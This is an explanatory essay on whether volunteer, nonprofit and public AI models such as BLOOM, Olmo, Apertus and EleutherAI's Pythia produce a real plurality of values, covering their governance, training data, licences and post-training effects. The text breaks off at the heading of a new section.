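# Community-governed and nonprofit AI models as a route to pluralism

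## Who builds models outside companies, and what pluralism would mean

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, make the models behind the popular chatbots. Volunteer collaborations, nonprofit research institutes, public universities, and networks that pool computers over the internet also build models, wholly or partly outside such companies. Far fewer people use these models. Still, supporters worry that a few companies' models will end up answering everyone's questions with the same political, moral and cultural assumptions, and they often propose these alternatives as a remedy.

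BigScience, the volunteer collaboration that built the BLOOM model, warned in *BLOOM* (2024) that when developers rank their own measures of performance above a system's effect on society, their values prevail over those of users. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) makes a similar complaint about AI systems generally and recommends "public AI" in response. It commissioned Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* (2025), which calls for transparent governance, accountability to the public and fair access to data and models.

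Governance here means who has the authority to decide a model's data, values, release and licence, and whom they answer to. It is an open question whether different governance gives a model different values or only reproduces companies' existing methods more openly.

### How a model is made, and where values enter

Most builders follow roughly the same steps. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has published its steps in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building the model family of the same name.

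The builder starts by collecting text, mostly web pages, with some scientific papers and computer code. The most obvious choice is which languages to include. The team behind Apertus, a Swiss public model, used text in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the mix was in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). They also left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. A company's data team or a volunteer working group can make choices like these, though copyright law determines some of them for everyone.

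Raw web text is full of spam and repetition, so builders next apply quality filters, which are rules or trained classifiers that select the pages that make up the pretraining corpus. Filters can unintentionally shift a model's values. *BLOOM* describes a case in which a block list meant to remove pornography also removed text by and about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. In another, developers treated a link from the forum site Reddit as a sign that a page was good, and the resulting models favoured US-centred views.

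In pretraining, the model predicts each next token, or fragment of text, in the corpus, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet answer as an assistant. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining took about 47 of the run's 56 days, on as many as 1,024 Nvidia chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole run cost $2.75 million at rental prices, excluding most of the research that led to the training method.

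The mix of text a base model is trained on seems to give it a position on immigration, even though nobody writes one in. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated the stance of training documents on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.88 with the stance of the models' answers. A correlation over eight issues and three model families doesn't show cause, but it is about what one would expect from a system that learns by imitating text.

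Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins by training the model to imitate example answers, which are good replies paired with questions. Many of these replies are synthetic data (text that another model, often a company's, wrote or scored). This step may affect values more than its size suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four small base models from Meta and Alibaba on two popular collections of example answers. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and an LLM judge (a model that scores another model's answers against stated criteria) marked every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

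One of the collections, WildChat, consists of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. The same model hardly became more neutral when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic collection, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The makers of both collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold views on immigration. A nonprofit that trains on WildChat therefore picks up some of GPT-3.5's habits, whatever its board or volunteers think about neutrality.

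Preference data comes next, in the form of pairs or rankings of answers that show the model which answer is better. With a standard public set of such pairs, Bhatia and colleagues found changes that they call minimal, although on climate change one of the three training algorithms they tried raised support by 0.27. Most shifts were smaller, plausibly because, as they suggest, the two answers in a standard pair tend to differ in style and length rather than in values. When they built 9,453 pairs in which the answers did disagree about values, direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 0.53. An older algorithm, which penalises the model for straying from its starting point, barely changed it. So a community that votes on ordinary answer pairs may change a model's tone and not much else. To change the model's values, it would need pairs whose answers differ in values and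 an algorithm that allows those differences to affect the model.

Many builders finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, so values have little influence on the reward. Ettinger and colleagues also apply the method to general chat, where no such check exists. There, whoever picks the grader and writes its criteria decides what a good answer is.

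The builder's last decision is how to release the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the "weights"), but the builder may keep the training data and code secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most models called open are only open-weight. The builder also chooses a licence, which may forbid some uses, and often sets a standing instruction that the chatbot receives before every conversation.

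### Four ways to organise the work

BigScience is the main example of a volunteer collaboration. Its founding members included Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and French language researchers. More than 1,200 people registered, and participants made decisions in 30 working groups, each with its own chairs, under a jointly written ethical charter. The volunteers gave their labour, and a French public grant paid for the largest expense, computing time on a state supercomputer.

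A board holds authority in a philanthropic nonprofit such as Ai2. Anyone can download Ai2's models, but doing so gives them no vote on the next one. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, and his money still pays for much of it, now mainly through the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, people with knowledge of the situation said in March 2026 that the fund was switching from a yearly grant for the whole institute to funding individual proposals, and would probably favour applied projects over building models. The fund replied that its strategies were still under development. Ai2 also has a share in a five-year, $152 million project supported by the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia. The board has to weigh this funding against costs that its chair described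 to GeekWire as "extraordinary" at the largest scale.

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Taxpayers fund all three institutions, and researchers at the universities lead the project. The researchers answer to their institutions and the law, but only indirectly to voters. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) presents the Swiss model as an alternative to corporate AI. *Policy 101* (Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir) uses "public AI" more broadly, counting nonprofits as well as government bodies among its builders, so the term alone does not identify who makes the decisions.

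A network of pooled computers is defined by its hardware. Training normally takes place in one data centre, but a pooled network spreads it over machines in many places, which their owners lend or rent out. Here too, people can help pay for a model without controlling it. Contributors may cover part of the cost of chips and electricity while a small team, often at a startup, picks the data and the training recipe. Unless the network also has some way of voting, contributors can influence it only by joining or leaving.

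Open release, nonprofit status and community decision-making are separate things, though people often conflate them. Nvidia releases open models called Nemotron, but it is one of the most profitable companies in the world, and no community sets the models' values. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who was a core contributor to Olmo 3, explains that Nvidia does this because it does not want power to concentrate in a few large customers who could design their own chips. He expects much of the money to disappear now that Jensen Huang has resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Ai2 is a nonprofit that releases its models openly, but its board and staff make the decisions.

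### Three things "pluralism" may mean

Pluralism can mean that people have a choice of models with different value profiles. A value profile is the pattern of political, moral and cultural positions that a model's answers show across many questions. The evidence that today's models are all alike is weaker than its reputation. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found strikingly similar responses. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, which seemed to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

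Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* About 80 per cent of the responses used a river metaphor, but the rest used many different images and did not form a second group. They also found that between 20 and 32 per cent of response pairs expressing different ideas passed the original threshold for "similar" because both responses answered the same request. Some excess similarity remained after they corrected for this, and neither research team collected human answers for comparison. Metaphors are not moral positions, but the same caution applies to values, since agreement between two models on most survey questions means little without knowing how often two people would agree.

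*Range within one model.* Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give three definitions, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. If *W(x)* is the set of reasonable answers to question *x*, the model's output is the whole of *W(x)*.
- A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a given perspective *a*, for instance that of a Catholic or a utilitarian, when a user asks for it.
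- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population *G* would. If 30 per cent of the population oppose a policy, then so do 30 per cent of the model's answers.

All three require someone to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives to allow, or which population to copy. The 2026 survey covers this in its second question, which is whose judgments should define success.

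Presenting a wider range of views within each model can reduce the differences between models. If every builder made a perfectly Overton-pluralistic model, all the models would give much the same answers and there would be almost no pluralism between them, though users would not obviously be worse off.

A fully open model lets outsiders inspect and change it, even if its answers are entirely conventional. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied six base models from four developers. The three from Ai2 and the Apertus project came with checkpoints from after each stage of post-training, so the study could follow how post-training changed them step by step. Ai2 still releases models for this purpose. On 30 November 2026 it announced Olmicro, five small models with checkpoints from throughout training, so that researchers can start from any checkpoint and test a different training recipe.

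Changing a model requires less openness than explaining it. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) observes that open weights alone partly enable communities to adapt a model to their own setting. Others want more than the ability to copy a model. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that a system can produce many outputs and collect many preferences while still imposing one way of describing the world. It argues that governance should let people contest the categories used in that description.

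### The argument, premise by premise

The case for community-governed and nonprofit models as a route to pluralism between models has four premises:

1. Different governance leads to different decisions about data, example answers, preferences and release.
2. Those decisions change the model.
3. The changed model differs in its values, and not only in its skills, languages or licence.
4. People use it.

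All four have to hold. Each of the cases that follow tests one or more of them.

The first premise can fail if builders outside companies imitate companies. These builders mostly want a model that works, and they judge it with the benchmarks that companies use. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 with Alibaba's and Google's models on mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and say that capabilities drove their development process. A board and a shareholder who both want a higher mathematics score may well pick the same data. BLOOM and Apertus are better tests of the premise than most models, because both projects wrote down their own principles.

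A group's decisions can also fail to affect the model, as happened with the standard preference pairs. The group can hold a long and fair consultation, turn the result into training data, and find that the example answers had already determined most of the outcome.

A result from Ceron and colleagues counts against the third premise. They chose three model families whose pretraining corpora do not overlap: Olmo 3, Pythia from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and Falcon 2 from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. None of the builders is an ordinary company, and they are not much like one another. Yet the stances expressed in the three corpora were very similar on the eight policy issues, and each corpus had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. This suggests that choosing different web pages does little to produce different politics, although the corpora are mostly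 English, so the finding may not carry over to a corpus like that of Apertus.

The fourth premise gets the least attention. Ai2's former chief executive told GeekWire that the institute's models and other releases had passed 33 million downloads. That is a lot for a nonprofit of about 200 people, but a download may be a researcher's experiment or an automated copy, and it does not show that anyone asked the model for guidance on a political issue such as immigration. Someone who cares mainly about inspection does not need the last two premises, because outsiders can still learn how a model got its values even if few people talk to it and those values are ordinary.

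## BLOOM: a volunteer collaboration with an ethical charter

In July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Companies trained most models of that size in private. BigScience wanted researchers outside those companies to have one they could study, and it wanted the people building it to agree on their values as they worked.

Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, trace the idea for the project to talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face and representatives of the two public bodies that built and run Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics chips. They soon settled on training a very large language model. In their request for computing time, they named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. The founders had therefore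 chosen the product and sketched some of the values before most volunteers arrived, although they recruited partners early, while much of the approach was still open.

### Who took part, and who decided

More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from only 365 of them. The contributors they could locate lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Only 24 people answered a closing survey. Most of them came from computer science, and some disliked how much English dominated the project.

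Ten proposed working groups grew to 30, partly because participants could start new ones. Participants talked on Hugging Face's Slack, and anyone could read their working documents. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) describes the decision rule as consensus rather than unanimity, meaning that people kept talking until they had dealt with all major objections. In a few cases, they gave up on consensus and asked a core organiser to decide.

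The rule came under strain when several groups disagreed about which personal details to delete from web pages, as Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) recount in *Social Context of LLMs*, a later post in the same series. Deleting more would protect people, but the available tools were imprecise, and a model also has to learn how numbers and dates work. The groups eventually agreed on a set of patterns covering details such as email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles.

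Hugging Face had more influence than the decision rule suggests. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not raise money, hire staff or pay contributors. When consensus was slow and a deadline was near, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own people. Two of its employees managed the programme, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked there, write that it is "far from certain" the project would have succeeded without this help. BigScience's organisers volunteered this point themselves, and they are also the source of most of what outsiders know about its governance.

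### A charter about how to work

The charter started as a shared document in which participants proposed values, which they then discussed regularly for months. Few people joined in at first, but more did once there was a draft to debate. Experts in applied ethics and law made the final revision. BigScience then adopted the charter through a questionnaire, which reached people with no time for ethical discussions but left less room for nuance.

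The charter lists five core values:

- Inclusivity covers non-discrimination and also a sense of belonging.
- Diversity applies to cultures, scientific fields and organisations.
- Reproducibility means that other researchers can repeat the work.
- Openness applies both to the process and to its results.
- Responsibility is individual and collective, and extends to the environment.

The charter also includes values that are means to these ends and that the group could replace over time. For example, interdisciplinary work serves inclusivity, and building a multilingual system serves diversity.

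The drafters considered utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology (the ethics of duty), but thought each pushes towards a single definition of what is valuable. They preferred the Confucian idea of harmony, in which differing values can coexist even when they conflict. The charter also gives any BigScience member who does not feel aligned with a value the right to object "at appropriate times and places". The charter sets no procedure for hearing the objection and does not specify what happens if others agree with it.

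The charter's five values all concern how researchers should treat one another, share their work and answer for its effects. Researchers can sign it without agreeing about abortion, immigration or religion, which is probably why people from dozens of countries could accept it. For the same reason, someone choosing training data could follow the charter faithfully and get no guidance on which moral or political views the model should express.

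### ROOTS: what the volunteers chose

The charter had its clearest effect on BLOOM's pretraining corpus, ROOTS, which holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. According to the *BLOOM* paper, the organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, they expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent participants could then add another language if they promised to select its sources and guide its processing.

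This rule favoured the people who volunteered. BigScience's charter included an immediate goal of covering the 20 most spoken languages, but the final list includes Basque and not Russian, Japanese or German.

To find sources, BigScience held hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and LatinX in AI. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants catalogued 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Participants also proposed 456 websites so that the English, Spanish and Chinese text would come from a wider range of countries. The team took these sites' pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

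People selected the sources for 62 per cent of the text in ROOTS. That figure includes computer code, which was about 11 per cent of the whole corpus, so roughly half of ROOTS was ordinary language from sources people had selected.

The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of Common Crawl text. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for using it. Earlier models had relied heavily on web crawls, so leaving out crawled text might have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. The catalogue also fell about a third short of the text they needed to make the best use of their computing time. Both reasons come from wanting a model like GPT-3, not from the charter, and they led a project with very different governance to use the same kind of data as companies.

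BigScience, however, used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which native speakers had set the filters' thresholds. The filters removed 5 per cent of the Basque documents and 49 per cent of the Bengali ones. Contributors also had to aim their lists of forbidden words at pornographic spam and leave out general terms about sexuality, which should have reduced the risk of deleting text by and about LGBTQ+ people.

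The sizes of the languages differ enormously. These shares are from Laurençon and colleagues or follow from the byte counts in the *BLOOM* paper:

| Part of ROOTS | Share of corpus |
|---|---|
| English | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 16.2% |
| French | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 10.9% |
| Computer code | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 4.6% |
| All 22 sub-Saharan African languages together | about 0.03% |
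| Chitumbuka, the smallest | about 0.00001% |

Nearly half the languages on the list together have less than a thousandth as much text as English. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has about 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella. Counting bytes also somewhat overstates the amount of text in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese and Arabic. Laurençon and colleagues attribute the mix of languages to the crowdsourcing effort, but volunteers could not have catalogued text that nobody had put online.

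Including a language in the training corpus did not guarantee that BLOOM could use it. On a translation measure where higher is better, BLOOM scored 45.0 from English to French but 2.6 from English to Yoruba. It scored 33.8 from Galician to French, even though Galician was not in the corpus, because Galician resembles Portuguese and other languages that were.

### A data governance plan without its organisation

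BigScience's most ambitious proposal was a permanent international body to govern the text afterwards. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Data Stewardship Organization, where the people who write, own, store and use language data could settle questions about it together.

Under the plan, a newspaper or archive would give its text to a host in its own region, on terms that the provider could help set. The host would lend the text to model developers, who would have to follow the same terms. The host would delete people's private information at their request. Developers might also have to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed period, so that deleted text did not remain in old copies. The central body would supply template agreements and a place to negotiate, but would not sign the contracts.

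BigScience had not managed to set up the full organisation when training began, and in June 2022 Jernite and colleagues still described it as under construction. Some parts of the plan did affect ROOTS. The team asked some providers for permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde* and Ai2, which managed a collection of scientific papers. It kept sources separate until late in the processing so it could trace each text to its origin. It released 223 of the corpus's 498 components for direct access and held back the others because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with their custodians. Researchers who needed the rest could apply for access.

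The supercomputer's timetable explains much of the shortfall. Akiki and colleagues write that a project should work out its governance before looking for sources, and find its sources before preparing the text. BigScience had to do much of this at once because it had a fixed slot on Jean Zay. Even the complete plan would have covered only copies of the text. A host could delete a document on request, but that would not undo BLOOM's training on it.

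### A licence with thirteen restrictions

BigScience first considered banning commercial use. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains that the group dropped the idea because it could not define "commercial" precisely, and because the harm from a use often depends more on its purpose than on whether anyone makes money from it. BigScience instead wrote a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, with help from a group that promotes such licences, as the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* recounts.

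Anyone may use BLOOM for free, including in a business, as long as they respect 13 restrictions, which also apply to models derived from BLOOM. BigScience based the restrictions on the charter, the model's known limitations and the draft of the European Union's AI Act. One clause bars people from publishing text generated by BLOOM without saying that a machine wrote it. When yjernite invited comments on BigScience's behalf in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this clause affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text and so works less well if the text is labeled.

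The most practical objection to the licence is that it may be hard to enforce. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) discusses a later, general version and describes a hypothetical case in which a company improves a BigScience model and a stranger uses the company's version to harass someone online. It is unclear whether the victim or BigScience could sue the stranger for breaking the licence, or whether only the company could. Enforcement looks even harder for BLOOM itself, because AboutCode's copy of the licence, *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), identifies the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", who had no organisation that could hire a lawyer.

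Jernite and colleagues make a more modest case for the restrictions, which they say are meant to dissuade people from harmful uses, work alongside regulation and inform later laws. A company's lawyers may well advise against a prohibited use even if a lawsuit is unlikely, but someone who already plans to harass people has much less reason to comply.

The licence also conflicts with the usual meaning of open source. The RAIL Initiative concedes that such licences don't meet the standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, because they restrict what people may do with the model. It still calls them "open", since people can reuse, adapt, share and sell the model for any purpose outside the restrictions. In *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, BigScience argues that openness and responsible use can be in tension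 without being incompatible. The dispute is partly about a word, but it has practical consequences because a developer who relies on the standard definition expects to be free to use the software for anything.

Licences of this kind spread well beyond BLOOM. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* adapted the text for other models with few changes, and by January 2024 more than 40,000 repositories on Hugging Face carried some form of RAIL licence. For pluralism, the restrictions may matter less than BigScience's statement in the preamble that it "does not aim to impose its values on potential users". BigScience limited what people could do with the model's answers without changing the answers themselves.

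### BLOOMZ: post-training for tasks

BLOOM was a base model, so post-training would have been the natural place to teach it the charter's values. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a different aim when they turned BLOOM into BLOOMZ in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*. They wanted the model to follow instructions, in many languages, for tasks it had not been trained on.

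BLOOM's developers fine-tuned it on xP3, a collection of 83 existing research datasets recast as instructions with answers. The tasks included translation, summarising, answering questions and writing computer code from a description. For example, when an instruction asks for "Je t'aime" in English, the model learns to produce "I love you". Volunteers had already written more than 2,000 instruction templates for the English part at hackathons. Excluding harmful content from that part was about as close as this stage came to a decision about values.

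BLOOMZ was trained on answers from research datasets, so it did not pick up the habits of a company's chatbot the way a model trained on WildChat does. The method also used no preference data, so nobody ranked answers by how inclusive or responsible they were. Muennighoff and colleagues explain their choice of data by its tasks and languages, without mentioning the charter.

The charter's multilingual aim carried over to BLOOMZ, with some loss. Muennighoff and colleagues tried to match the languages of ROOTS, but English's share rose from 30 to 39 per cent. Twi, a Ghanaian language, appeared only in translation exercises. In the main version, all the instructions were in English, even when the text to work on was not. On a multilingual reasoning test where guessing would score 33 per cent, BLOOMZ scored about 53 with English instructions and about 40 when people had translated them into the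 test's languages. Training on machine-translated instructions raised the lower score to about 44 and reduced accuracy in English somewhat, but English instructions still gave better results.

### What the governance changed

Akiki and colleagues say that a much smaller team, with some modelling groups, the engineers and a few people to filter an existing crawl, could have trained a multilingual model. The difference between that project and BLOOM is a fair estimate of what the wider collaboration added: the catalogue of sources, a say for speakers over their own languages, the charter, the licence and unusually thorough documentation. Participants wrote the model's documentation together, largely in live sessions. In keeping with the charter's promise on the environment, BigScience estimated BLOOM's training emissions at 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including those from making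 the hardware and keeping it running while idle.

These are real effects on the model and on what outsiders can learn about it, but there is much less evidence about its political and moral answers. BigScience gave BLOOM 1,677 pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, and asked which was more likely or realistic. BLOOM scored 49.8 per cent in English and 50.6 in French, where 50 means no overall preference. The *BLOOM* paper takes this as a sign of limited bias, but warns that the test covers few languages and situations. BLOOM may instead have failed to understand the question, which would also produce a score of about 50. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it did little better than chance on several other tasks when it had no examples to follow. On a separate set of English tests, BLOOM was average for bias and slightly more toxic than average.

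*Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) provides the best evidence that BLOOM's values might differ. It compared models' moral scores with answers to international opinion surveys. The smallest BLOOMZ, with 560 million parameters, showed more positive correlations with Pew Research Center data than earlier models in the study. But across ten wordings of the prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.28, and three were negative. Because rewording the prompt can reverse the result, it is hard to attribute the average to the charter. A model's scores may also match survey answers well because it contains more information about what people in different countries believe, regardless of the positions it expresses itself.

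Testing whether the volunteers' choice of sources changed the values in BLOOM's answers would require a comparison model with the same design and amount of training, but trained only on ordinary web-crawl text. If the two models answered moral questions differently, the choice of sources would be the likely cause. Without that comparison, BLOOM supports the first two premises of the case for pluralism, since its governance led to different decisions and some of them changed the model, but it does not show that the values in its answers changed.

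### After the release

BLOOM's performance is now only of historical interest. In 2022 it was roughly as accurate in English as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than newer company models. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a Google base model on the same instructions as BLOOMZ. That model had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as BLOOMZ, yet it scored higher on several tests. They attributed this partly to the smaller model's design and longer pretraining.

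The organised work more or less ended with a workshop on 27 May 2022, before the model was released. Some groups carried on with narrower projects, none of which set out to build a second BLOOM. BigCode applied the approach to models that write computer code, and its *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* kept the idea of a licence with restrictions on use. BigLAM and a European-funded consortium working on speech and text also grew out of the collaboration.

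BigScience's structure seems a more likely reason for the lack of a successor than low enthusiasm. Almost 70 per cent of respondents to the closing survey said they would join a follow-up and none refused, though the keenest participants were probably the most likely to respond. The informal structure let people from industry join without much paperwork from their employers, but it left no budget or staff when the computing grant ran out. Akiki and colleagues say that a legal entity would have taken too long to create. A successor would have needed a new grant, another host willing to lend its employees, and hundreds of people with time to spare. Apertus, a later attempt to tie a model to a written charter, could draw on the existing staff and computers of its three Swiss partners, all public institutions.

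## EleutherAI: from a chat group to a research nonprofit

EleutherAI began with even less structure than BigScience, but it has lasted longer. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. They wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced without releasing the model itself. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields.

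EleutherAI's aim of copying a company's model so that others could study it probably shaped its models more than its governance did. That aim gave it good reason to stay close to the company's recipe.

### Who decides

EleutherAI had no formal membership in its Discord years. Anyone could join the server, read nearly every channel and call themselves a member. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, recruited volunteers in the chat and then asked for a share of the group's computing time. Phang and colleagues describe no vote or written rule for granting these requests. Volunteers gained influence over a project by starting it or doing much of the work, and a few people with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks.

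This could produce models that companies weren't making. One team of volunteers trained Polyglot-Ko, a series of Korean models, when nearly all large models were in English, Chinese or a mix of many languages.

The founders still steered the group as a whole. According to EleutherAI's early FAQ, Leahy set the general direction, Stella Biderman coordinated the work, Gao led the work on data and Black led model training. The organisers held a vote on a new name to replace the original, LibreAI, but few people voted, so they picked one themselves. When Leahy stepped down in 2023, he handed over the leadership himself, whereas a democratic association would have been expected to hold an election. He wrote that he was "handing full control and responsibility for EleutherAI to my trusted friends".

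Companies supplied the computers. Google provided its own AI chips through a research programme, and in January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised enough graphics chips to train a model the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI recounted after its first year that, in return, it would thank CoreWeave loudly, make a smaller version of the model and publish the weights. No money changed hands. Biderman told members that CoreWeave was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly", so the company had a commercial interest in openness. It probably had no influence on the training text, which the group had published the day before CoreWeave made its promise.

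EleutherAI's weak point turned out to be its reliance on unpaid work. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest language model anyone could download freely. Several leaders then left for OpenAI, the image-generation company Stability AI or start-ups of their own, and EleutherAI later admitted that those who remained sometimes wondered if the group was finished. Biderman spent that summer planning a reorganisation. In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a nonprofit research institute, with more than twenty regular contributors now working full-time. Biderman and two colleagues ran it, and a board that included Leahy and the academic Colin Raffel guided them.

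The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* names Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the design company Canva and the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman among the early funders. Foundations came later, including Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $2.6 million over four years for research into how models work internally. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), the institute had an annual budget of under $3 million, and Biderman had turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million if it gave up its nonprofit status. Refusing kept investors out but left EleutherAI without the money to train a large assistant.

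EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, with Biderman as executive director, and about a dozen regular volunteers. It still keeps its Discord server open to everyone, although it asks people who are just learning about AI research mainly to observe. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month and over $1 million distributed to community projects. Volunteers can still join projects and propose their own, but the staff's work no longer depends on people's spare time.

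### The Pile: 22 components and their weights

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text either, so the volunteers assembled their own. They disliked the average quality of Common Crawl, which also supplied much of BLOOM's text, and looked for smaller and better collections. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe the resulting pretraining corpus, which holds 886 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 components. Grouped by kind, the components have these shares:

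| Kind of text | Components | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pile-CC (from Common Crawl), OpenWebText2 | 28.1% |
| Research | PubMed Central, ArXiv, PubMed Abstracts, PhilPapers, NIH grant abstracts | 27.1% |
| Books | Books3, Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 | 15.0% |
| Law, patents and parliament | FreeLaw, US patent backgrounds, EuroParl | 10.5% |
| Code and mathematics problems | GitHub, DeepMind Mathematics | 8.8% |
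| Discussion and email | Stack Exchange, Ubuntu chat logs, Hacker News, Enron emails | 6.8% |
| Subtitles | OpenSubtitles, YouTube Subtitles | 2.2% |
| Encyclopedia | English Wikipedia | 1.5% |

These shares depend on a component's size and on how many times it appears in one pass through the corpus. Gao and colleagues included the Common Crawl text once, the biomedical papers in PubMed Central twice and Wikipedia three times. PubMed Central, at 90 GiB, therefore counts as about 181 GiB out of a weighted total of 1,254 GiB, or 14.4 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent without the weighting. Common Crawl's share falls from 27.5 to 18.1 per cent, though it remains the largest component.

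Gao and colleagues give a reason for each component, citing skills, style or quality but not political or religious balance. They hoped that ArXiv would help models learn mathematics, that Stack Exchange would help with answering questions and that film subtitles would provide natural dialogue. They followed OpenAI in giving extra weight to text they considered better.

The mixture is still a value choice, since someone who wanted a model to write like a parish newsletter or a trade union leaflet would have chosen a different one. The Pile gives more than nine times as much weight to biomedical research as to Wikipedia, and more to computer code than to court opinions. The volunteers used Reddit votes to judge the quality of web pages for OpenWebText2, so Reddit's users helped select a tenth of the corpus. The volunteers also considered the US Congressional Record and a collection of erotic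 stories but left both out, while including the proceedings of the European Parliament. Each decision affects which ways of writing and arguing a model treats as ordinary.

However, Ceron and colleagues found much the same policy stances in the Pile as in the other two corpora they studied.

### Pythia: models for studying training

In 2023 EleutherAI used the Pile to train models intended for scientists. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a copy without near-duplicate documents. They trained all the models in each set of eight on the same text in the same order. They also saved 154 checkpoints per model and published tools for reconstructing the exact training data used up to each checkpoint.

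This allows researchers to test whether a piece of training text causes a behaviour. In one experiment, Biderman and colleagues returned to a late checkpoint and repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of training with most gendered pronouns changed to feminine ones. The change reduced gender bias on a benchmark designed to measure it. Outsiders could not run that experiment on GPT-3, or on a model whose developer released only the weights.

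All 16 are base models. There was a good scientific reason to leave out post-training, which would have added a second influence to a project about how models learn from a pretraining corpus. Members interested in training on preference data had also moved to a separate lab, CarperAI, the year before. EleutherAI therefore never had to decide what an assistant should say about abortion or immigration.

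Biderman and colleagues were equally cautious about languages. They considered a multilingual corpus but did not feel qualified to check the existing ones, and they wanted to stay close to common practice so that Pythia could serve as a baseline. That is sensible for a scientific instrument, but it also means they chose English partly because other developers had.

### Does a base model leave the choice to its users?

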